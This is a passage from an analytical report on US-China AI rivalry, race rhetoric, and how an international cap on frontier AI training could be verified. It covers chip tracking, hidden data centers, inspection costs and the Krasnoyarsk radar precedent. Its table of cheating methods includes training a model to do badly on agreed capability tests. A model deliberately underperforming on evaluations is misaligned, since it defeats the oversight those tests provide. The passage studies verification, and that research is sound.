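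Five days after the order, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes the post announcing it, which gives its task as to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as its head and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office as the other members. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and are supposed to consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The News International's *Trump's Super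 Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not specify any powers, actions or oversight.

The Force's declared aim is to stay ahead, so it counts as a superiority program by definition. As of December 2026 it was still more an announcement than a working program, but it may become important because a committee under the intelligence director with direct access to the president could move a lot of money and people.

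### What Beijing announced

AI Plus means adding AI to existing industries and services. In guidelines from August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach more than 70 percent adoption in six broad areas by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The areas include science, industry, consumer goods and government. Because these goals are for use, China could meet them with models well behind the American frontier, as long as those models were cheap and good enough for a factory or a clinic.

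The 15th Five-Year Plan sounds more competitive. The government based it on recommendations from October 2025, in which the Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and several other technologies. The leadership also endorsed AI Plus.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after Trump released *Winning the Race*. The Chinese document supports a central role for the UN, common safety standards and help for poorer countries, and Li also proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation. The plan does not call for developers to stop at any particular capability, so it proposes cooperation rather than the kind of mutual restraint found in the ABM Treaty.

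None of these three documents states an aim as blunt as Trump's promise to keep the American lead. China's closest equivalent is an older document, the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017. It set the goal of making China the world's "primary" center of AI innovation by 2030, in the usual English translation. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", which would allow for other major centers.

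Xi was more direct with other party leaders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes him telling a Politburo study session in October 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". FitzGerald's rule for Soviet sources was to trust what a government tells the people who have to carry out its plans. By that rule, Chinese leaders also want to lead in AI, or at least not depend on anyone else for it, and the Shanghai plan's generous language is a poor guide to their aims at home.

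### How Chinese officials and analysts read the American programs

China's Foreign Ministry reacted mildly to the new American vocabulary. Asked about the term "super intelligence" in the American summary of Xi's visit, a spokesperson said on September 26, 2026, that China respected the American choice. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports the spokesperson's suggestion that countries seek consensus as the technology develops. Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) ran the answer in Chinese, next to the news that the two presidents had agreed to an AI dialogue.

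That context probably explains much of the tone. Xi had finished a state visit two days earlier, and the ministry would hardly have wanted to start a quarrel over a word so soon afterward. The spokesperson also spoke three days before Trump signed the renaming order. The statement therefore shows what the ministry would overlook for the sake of the visit, but little about how the government judged the programs. When Trump announced the Force, Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) gave it one neutral sentence.

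Chinese officials had used much harsher language about other American policies. Abiri cites a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council in which Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony", forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' progress. Nine months earlier, the United States had banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Zhang was complaining about American actions. The contrast between his speech and the later, milder answer suggests that Beijing objects more to losing chips than to hearing boasts, although one speech and one answer to a question are weak evidence.

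A fuller and less diplomatic reading appeared on October 15 in Mei Yang's *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a Chinese-language essay that the website Sina republished from the Greater Bay Area Review. Mei argues that Washington is turning AI from a commercial industry into a project of national strategic competition. Because large models now depend on chips, electricity, manufacturing and military demand, Mei says, the American government has decided to organize the contest itself.

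Mei interprets the change of name as a way to protect the industry. In this account, the White House wants to speed up the systems that exist today and handle the frightening questions about machines that outthink people separately and more slowly. Fear of AI would then do less to delay investment or the construction of data centers, which need land, power and water and have met local opposition. But the order's text does not yet support this reading, because it puts today's systems and "super intelligence" in the same category, as Dickey's account of the definition shows. Mei acknowledges the old definition but expects the new one to separate them, and it may.

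Mei treats the Force with similar respect, comparing it to the "leading groups" through which senior Chinese officials direct several ministries at once, and sees it as an attempt to combine scattered American strengths. The report in The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, instead stressed that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have. Translation may widen this gap slightly, because Mei renders "Force" as *budui*, the ordinary Chinese word for a military unit, although Mei describes the membership accurately.

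This looks like the Soviet experience with SDI, where people in Moscow sometimes took the program more seriously than Americans who knew its condition. But Mei doesn't conclude that cooperation is pointless. Mei writes that Washington still cares about risk but has changed its priorities, and the editor expects in the introduction that rivalry over development will continue alongside joint work to prevent dangers.

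Other Chinese analysts are less impressed. Jiang Yuhao argued in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that a new label would not solve AI's economic problems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang says that the productivity gains have gone mostly to software developers and data center operators, that AI models handle routine office tasks but lack the unwritten knowledge of skilled workers, and that a handful of companies steer research toward replacing people. Jiang prefers AI Plus, which combines free models with the expertise of small firms. The point about routine tasks was already out of date in October 2026. Still, the essay is evidence that some Chinese analysts see American AI spending as wasteful, and a government that believed this would concede little to stop it.

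Two essays and a few press statements can't establish what Xi's advisers believe. Mei and Jiang wrote for Chinese readers, so what they wrote is more informative than the ministry's polite statements, but nobody outside the government knows whether officials with any influence agree with them.

### How American officials and analysts read China's programs

American politicians in both parties mostly describe China's AI effort as an attempt to overtake the United States. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". OpenAI warned the White House that year of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", which matches the target date in China's 2017 plan. Abiri, who collected these quotations,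 also describes similar arguments from Google and Anthropic. Companies that want fewer rules and more electricity have an obvious reason to stress the threat, though they may still be right about it.

Intelligence officials tend to emphasize theft. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The June 2026 order likewise makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries. On this view, China's program includes whatever its spies can take from American companies, so Chinese policy documents describe only part of it.

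Some American proposals have gone well beyond the evidence about China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued a report whose first recommendation was a program like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI before anyone else. The report offered little evidence that Beijing had such a crash program. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb that turned out to be years away.

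The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work supports a calmer reading of AI Plus. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first, and that China has been weaker at spreading new technologies than at producing them. On this view, AI Plus looks like an attempt to fix a domestic weakness. It would still make China richer and probably stronger, but an American government could tolerate it more easily than a secret project to build a decisive weapon.

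American commentary on U.S. programs also matters to Beijing, because Chinese analysts follow it. A December commentary in RealClearPolitics by Frances Townsend, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, is titled *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). That title would support a Chinese reader's suspicion that the Force was more than a committee.

### Which Chinese efforts answer American ones?

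Podvig dated each Soviet program to see whether SDI could have caused it. A researcher doing the same for China's AI programs has to rely on public documents. Abiri admits that evidence about Beijing's motives is more circumstantial than evidence about Washington's, because outsiders can't see Beijing's internal debates.

Much of the Chinese effort predates Trump's second term. The development plan dates from 2017, and Li Qiang introduced the phrase "AI Plus" in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024. China's proposals for global AI governance go back at least to an initiative Xi announced in October 2023. A national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) registered as a company on January 17, 2025, four days before Trump announced Stargate.

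These efforts predate Stargate, but they could still have been responses to the United States. The Obama administration published reports on AI strategy in October 2016. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked Go player in China, two months before the State Council issued its development plan. If the plan was a response to anything foreign, it may well have been a response to a demonstrated capability, which would have existed whatever presidents said in their speeches.

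It is harder to identify efforts that sped up because of American announcements. Within days of the Stargate announcement, Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing for the AI industry over five years. This may have been a reply, but a state bank would need more than a few days to prepare such a plan, so the bank may have already had it ready and timed its release to follow Stargate.

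Chinese ministries and local governments adopted AI faster in 2025, but the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek is at least as plausible a cause as alarm about Stargate. DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to the best American models at a low price, on January 20, the day before the Stargate announcement. The two events were too close together for their timing to show which one led to the faster adoption.

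The summer of 2025 raises the same difficulty. The State Council approved the AI Plus guidelines on July 31, eight days after the American Action Plan, but guidelines that cover most of the economy must have been in preparation for months. Li's governance plan came only three days after the American plan, at an annual conference whose date had been set long before. Chinese diplomats can't have written it in three days, though they may have enjoyed its contrast with the American plan.

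China's drive to make its own chips looks much more like a response to export controls than to boasts about AI dominance. Xi told a Politburo study session on April 25, 2025 that the country had to master high-end chips and basic software. Earlier that month, Washington had restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with previous controls. China's largest state semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) for its third phase in May 2024, compared with about 139 billion for its first in 2014. The five-year plan's "extraordinary measures" also focus on products that American controls make hard to buy. This focus is stronger evidence than the timing, because a government responding mainly to boasts would have no special reason to put so much money into lithography machines.

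Even here, the controls are only part of the explanation. The fund began eight years before the broad controls of October 2022, and Chinese leaders have wanted technological independence for decades. But Xi's speech of October 2018 came a few months after the United States briefly cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE from American parts, so it too may have been partly a reaction. American restrictions probably enlarged an existing policy and made it more urgent, though nobody can say by how much.

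Labels add to the confusion, as they did with SK-1000, the Soviet program that included the Mir space station. Chinese firms and local governments have a strong incentive to label their existing plans AI Plus. Americans relabel things too. Mei writes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, now calls data centers "super intelligence factories". An analyst in either capital who counted such labels would see a surge of new activity, even though much of it would be existing work that had been renamed.

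### Does race language do harm of its own?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that talk of a race damages AI policy whether or not the race is real. The title plays on "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other. In Abiri's account, officials and companies present AI as a contest for national survival, which makes regulation look like helping the enemy. Governments then drop safety rules to go faster, a trade Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Their rivals do the same, and everyone ends up with more dangerous systems.

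The trade makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- The speed gained by deregulating produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down a lot.
- The lead is worth more to national security than the protection the rules gave.

Abiri questions whether the American lead can last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That figure describes scores up to early 2025, and models with similar scores can still differ greatly in what they can do. The best openly released Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones at the end of 2026. The United States had kept renewing a short lead, whereas Trump promises a permanent one and Abiri describes one that is disappearing.

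Whether deregulation lengthens a country's lead in AI depends on how the follower keeps up. Suppose a testing rule delays every new American model by one month, and a Chinese company matches each model six months after its release. If the Chinese company works by copying, dropping the rule brings both releases forward by a month. The lead is still six months, and both countries have a less tested model sooner. If the Chinese company follows its own timetable, dropping the rule stretches the lead to seven months. American officials who warn that China gets ahead by stealing are describing something close to the copying case, so their warning is a good argument for better security at the laboratories but a weak argument for fewer rules.

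Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules comes largely from research on environmental regulation, which has found small effects on competitiveness and sometimes useful innovation. This is suggestive, but car makers under emissions standards were not trying to beat a rival by a few months. The third assumption is the hardest to test. Abiri argues that deregulation makes large-scale cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later, and that it could eventually leave people with AI systems they can't control. A supporter of faster development could answer that some of these dangers would be worse if China built the same systems first.

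There is fairly good evidence that talk of an AI race influences American politics. In their 2025 submissions to the White House, OpenAI and Google both opposed state AI laws partly on national security grounds, and Google asked for federal law to override those that affect frontier models. Trump has repeatedly cited American leadership as a reason to loosen rules. But the argument doesn't always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned of losing to China, and the House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Some politicians also use the race to argue for regulation, saying that trustworthy products will sell better.

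For China, Abiri points to the July 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulators dropped a draft requirement for advance licensing but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict control of political content. They could equally have made this limited change to help the economy, without considering the United States.

Deregulation at home could also weaken cooperation abroad in a way that missile defense never did. Nixon could carry out the ABM Treaty by giving orders to the Pentagon and asking Congress not to pay for more sites. A president who agreed to limit frontier AI would need laws and inspectors to bind private companies. If Washington has convinced voters that such laws amount to surrender, it can offer a rival very little. On the day Trump signed the renaming order, his administration got leading companies to sign a safety commitment, but the commitment was voluntary.

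The link between the language itself and failed diplomacy is less clear. The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. But Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue in the same week that Trump boasted to the UN about the American lead.

Defenders of race language usually reply to critics that the competition exists whatever people call it. In 2018 Xi spoke of occupying the high ground, China's armed forces want AI as much as America's do, and each country is spending heavily to avoid depending on the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that a pause by American developers would hand power to adversaries with different values. This reasoning resembles Gray's view that politics comes first.

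This reply is sound but misses Abiri's main point. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* accepts that AI raises serious security problems and asks whether removing safety rules would solve them. Two countries can compete hard while each still gains from testing its own models. The reply works better against people who hope that gentler words would reassure a rival, since Reagan's assurance in 1983 that he sought no military superiority did not calm Andropov.

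## Verifiable limits: what an AI agreement could count and inspect

A limit on AI would have to apply to something an inspector can count or measure, because governments can't inspect one another's intentions. Under the 1972 agreements, American satellites counted missile silos and defense sites. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, because no photograph shows what a model can do. But training the most capable models still takes thousands of specialized chips, which take up space, draw power and give off heat.

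### What there is to count

Negotiators could limit chips, the data centers that hold them, the computing used in a single training run, what the finished models can do, or how people use them.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector could observe | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, serial numbers, the location of each chip | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad through cloud services, or build a secret factory |
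| Data centers | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Disguise a site, or spread the chips over many small ones |
| Computing per training run | Chip logs, network traffic, a rerun of part of the declared work | Falsify the logs, declare one run as several, or train at a hidden site |
| Model abilities | Scores on agreed tests | Train the model to do badly on the tests, or improve it afterward |
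| Uses | Records, interviews, demonstrations | Change the software once the inspectors leave |

The limits further down the table are closer to the actual danger, but the evidence is weaker. Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that there is no comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

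Most proposals therefore cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this approach "imprecise" but adopts it because nobody understands the dangers well enough to restrict them directly. Supporters of a cap disagree widely about where to set it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that the four with specific caps ranged from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandfold difference.

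The strictest of these caps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information. A president who has promised to keep that lead would find the agreement very hard to sign.

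### Checking the declared sites

An inspector has to confirm that declared data centers are doing what their owners say and that no undeclared ones exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Security features in chips could log what the chips ran. Devices on network cables could record the data passing between chips, and outside sensors could measure power use. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and espionage.

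Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence even against a state determined to hide a violation, and that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a serious attacker. Whistleblower programs could start soonest, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

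Power meters alone would only weakly constrain a cheater, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that rerunning the declared work would leave far less room for hidden computing. Neither method helps if the computing happens in a building the inspectors don't know about.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the hardest part of the problem. New chips are easier to track than chips already in use because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly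 a million of the rest.

How easily a computing site can be spotted depends mostly on its size. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. In one test, software for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

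How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. Suppose the cap is $10^{27}$ operations and each hidden chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that. The time that $n$ chips need to reach the cap is

$$t = \frac{10^{27}}{n \times 10^{15} \times 0.4}\ \text{seconds}.$$

| Hidden chips | Approximate power use | Time to reach $10^{27}$ operations |
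|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | About 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 megawatts | About a month |

A cap this high looks fairly enforceable, because a site small enough to hide easily would train too slowly to be worth hiding. A cheater would also gain little by secretly training up to the cap, since that much training is allowed in the open. Even 100,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to reach ten times the cap.

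A lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to enforce because it is easier to break in secret. At the $10^{24}$ cap that Scher and colleagues propose, 10,000 hidden chips would reach the limit in three days, and a single container of 100 would reach it in nine and a half months. Their draft therefore requires monitoring of even very small groups of chips.

Better algorithms push negotiators toward low caps. Suppose a dangerous ability takes $8 \times 10^{27}$ operations to produce today, eight times the cap, and the computing it needs halves every year. After three years it would take $10^{27}$, and any party could openly train a model with that ability without breaking a rule. To keep the ability out of reach, the parties would have to halve the cap every year too. After three years the cap would be $1.25 \times 10^{26}$, and the 10,000 hidden chips that needed eight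 years to reach the original cap could reach the new one in one year.

Scher and colleagues would deal with this by also restricting research on algorithms and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. But an algorithm can start as an idea on a whiteboard, so inspectors would have much less to examine than when they count chips. A cap on training also doesn't cover abilities that a model gains later, for example when its owner lets it use more computing power on each answer.

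### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty was easier to verify than any of these limits on AI would be, and the Soviet Union still broke it. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defense. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast, across Soviet territory, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files.

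The radar was 30 stories high, so nobody could deny that it existed, but the two governments argued about its purpose. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. But Vitalii Kataev, the defense industry adviser, wrote in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. George Washington University has published the note.

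Moscow then sought something in return for dismantling the equipment. A Soviet options paper, also published by George Washington University, suggested doing so if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, the same commitment Gorbachev had sought at Reykjavik. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Soviet officials made a similar offer in public in July 1988. Washington refused to make concessions in exchange for compliance with a treaty the Soviet Union had already signed. After a formal review of the treaty that August, the American delegation complained that Moscow was still making "unacceptable demands", in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988).

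The following year, in September 1989, Foreign Minister Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Soviet officials had put the radar there for convenience and to save money, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition was under way by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

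Supporters and opponents of arms control can both use this story. The United States caught the violation before the radar was working, and the treaty survived. But the Soviet government denied the violation for six years, including nearly three after Kataev had admitted it in writing. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* recalled in 1989 that the violation had also helped Reagan's officials argue that the country needed SDI. Moscow then tried to trade away the radar for limits on that American superiority program.

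A dispute that long would defeat an AI agreement, because the hidden site with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap in under ten months and its owner could copy the finished model within hours. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors would have to detect a forbidden run while it was still running, and that the agreement would need a rapid procedure for challenging the run and penalties agreed in advance.

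### When should a limit end?

Most proposals cover what to restrict in much more detail than when to lift the restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on the second question. The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training runs, and that some countries outside the agreement have a weaker ability to build frontier models. No signatory can shut down another's chips, so a violator mainly risks its reputation. Finke doesn't expect the cap to stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

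Finke looked at comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none spells out what achievement would bring it to an end. They mostly say how an unhappy member can leave. Finke then rates seven possible conditions for raising or ending the cap against four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition shows that the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
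- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it.
- **Sovereignty:** whether it leaves a country a way out if its judgment changes.
- **Precedent:** whether it has worked in earlier agreements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the agreement | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
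| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It gets the best score for accuracy, but nobody has a good way to define it. One of Finke's examples is a requirement that a model resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one trial, paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to defeat such a model, and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

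Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This is sensible if experts are likely to know more in five years, but it postpones the hardest question, which may be no easier to answer by then. Finke acknowledges that companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand. A government that still intended to win could do the same.

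Any signatory could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, compared with six months under the ABM Treaty. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data center so far took to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to compete. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the dispute over how the United States used the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause in 2002.

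A short notice period protects members from outsiders but not from one another. A signatory could build up a million chips for permitted work, give notice, and reach $10^{27}$ operations a month after leaving, which would give the others about five months' warning. Russia, by contrast, had years to respond after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### What the inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors who can see everything relevant to an agreement will also see things that would help the other side in a war. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat. They think this can't be the whole answer, because a country could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and then nobody would have to trust it.

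On their account, inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than is safe, no agreement is possible.

This helps explain which weapons countries have managed to limit. In the 1920s the naval powers capped battleships, which spies could count from outside a shipyard. They failed to limit aircraft, because the same factories could build bombers and airliners, and inspectors would have had to go inside. British leaders opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies the country had. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved enough to check compliance without anyone entering the other country.

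For the INF Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections of any site at any time, then realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. Negotiators settled for letting American inspectors watch one Soviet missile plant, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details about permitted missiles.

Iraq is the clearest case of failure. By 1996 it had suspended its programs to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To check thoroughly, they would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had people on the inspection teams. American officials took this obstruction as a sign of guilt, and that misreading contributed to the invasion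 of 2003.

In the earlier bargaining example, A and B each lose 10 by racing. Suppose that inspections would expose some of each side's secrets. That loss would narrow the range of deals.

| Cost of inspection to A | Cost to B | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 6 | 8 | 46 | 52 | 46 to 52 |
| 12 | 9 | 52 | 51 | None |

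The width of the range is $(c_A + c_B) - (i_A + i_B)$, where $i_A$ and $i_B$ are the costs of inspection. If the inspection costs total more than 20, no deal is possible, even if both sides would have honored one.

This arithmetic counts an exposed secret only as a loss, but the other side may benefit from learning it, and the two could adjust the split to make up for some of the loss. Coe and Vaynman's objection is harder to overcome. A country can't credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors saw, so before letting them in, the other side has to assume that the inspecting country will use what they learn.

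Daley applies this reasoning to AI. An inspector who checked a large training run could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a company organizes its most valuable process. AI would also make inspectors better spies by helping them combine harmless-looking records of power use, outages and hiring to infer a laboratory's plans. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads countries to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and opponents at home use that doubt to demand inspections that increase the fear.

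As a partial remedy, Daley proposes designing equipment that reveals only whether the inspected side is complying and lets that side see exactly what information leaves the building. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant worked roughly this way. Nobody has yet shown that equipment in a data center could do the same against a hostile government.

### The case that no limit can be verified

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think the whole effort is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, they argue that the same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say inspections and ceilings don't work for the things that matter in AI, which are computing time, model files, engineers and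 electricity.

They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could decide which rules its own companies obeyed. China is behind in frontier models and chips, so secretly ignoring a limit that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring data centers, cites a similar worry from JD Vance. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know whether to support a pause, because China might not pause too.

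Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny its rivals chips and manufacturing tools and to develop AI as fast as possible. They admit that the current controls have gaps. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. At least eleven Chinese organizations have also tried to access restricted chips through cloud services.

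They are largely right about uses and abilities, which inspectors can't see from outside a model. They are less convincing about computing, because a site with 100,000 chips needs about 100 megawatts of electricity and a great deal of cooling, whatever its owner says. Their policy also depends on tracking chips, since the United States can't keep chips from China if it doesn't know where they go. They could reply that the smuggling shows how badly governments track chips, but export officials work without Chinese help, while an agreement could require China to declare its chips and admit inspectors.

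The prediction that China would cheat is plausible, though nobody can test it on an AI agreement that doesn't exist. It also doesn't settle the matter, because cheating can be detected, as it was when the Soviet Union cheated at Krasnoyarsk and the United States noticed. A country with a free press and independent courts would find it harder to hide a violation than China would, which is why American negotiators in the Cold War usually wanted inspections more than Soviet ones did. This asymmetry is a good argument against a treaty without inspectors. Whether an equal cap would favor the country that is behind is a question about the terms of a deal and has little to do with verification.

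Their best point is that catching a violator may not lead to a response. After the First World War, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did very little about it. The AI proposals are weak here too. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover how to respond to a violation, and Finke relies mainly on the violator's fear for its reputation.

Daley adds a caution about the standard of proof. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not findings from the scientists who studied earthquakes. The two governments ended up with a treaty that left out underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement will always be able to describe a way around it, and its supporters will be tempted to dismiss even one that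 would work.

### Do superiority programs make inspection harder?

Stargate and similar projects make limits easier to verify in one respect because they put enormous numbers of chips in a few places that satellites can see. Private companies also own most of these sites. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest at civilian sites that play no part in national security, because there is less for a foreign inspector to steal.

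A government that sees AI as a contest for national survival will want its armed forces and weapons laboratories to use the best models, which will put military secrets in the same data centers that inspectors would need to visit. The Genesis Mission already relies on computers at laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Negotiators could exempt military sites, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did in practice by concentrating on reactors and enrichment plants, but an exempt data center could run a forbidden training job as easily as an inspected one. Companies that tighten their security against Chinese spies will also be less willing to let Chinese inspectors in.

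As the industry grows, a chip inventory with the same percentage error misses more chips. If the world has 20.2 million frontier chips, an inventory that is 99.5 percent accurate misses about 100,000 of them, enough to reach $10^{27}$ operations in nine and a half months if they were all in one place. If the total doubles, the same error rate misses about 200,000.

Rivalry over chips may do the most lasting damage to verification. The best method for tracking new chips depends on the few companies, nearly all outside China, that make the essential parts and machines. American export controls have given China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, more chips will come from factories that nobody abroad can monitor without Chinese consent. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American advantage in these technologies will last another five to ten years. A shared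 inventory of chips would be easiest to set up during that time, but that is also when Washington has the most reason to use its advantage to stay ahead.

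## Leverage in AI: what each side could offer to give up

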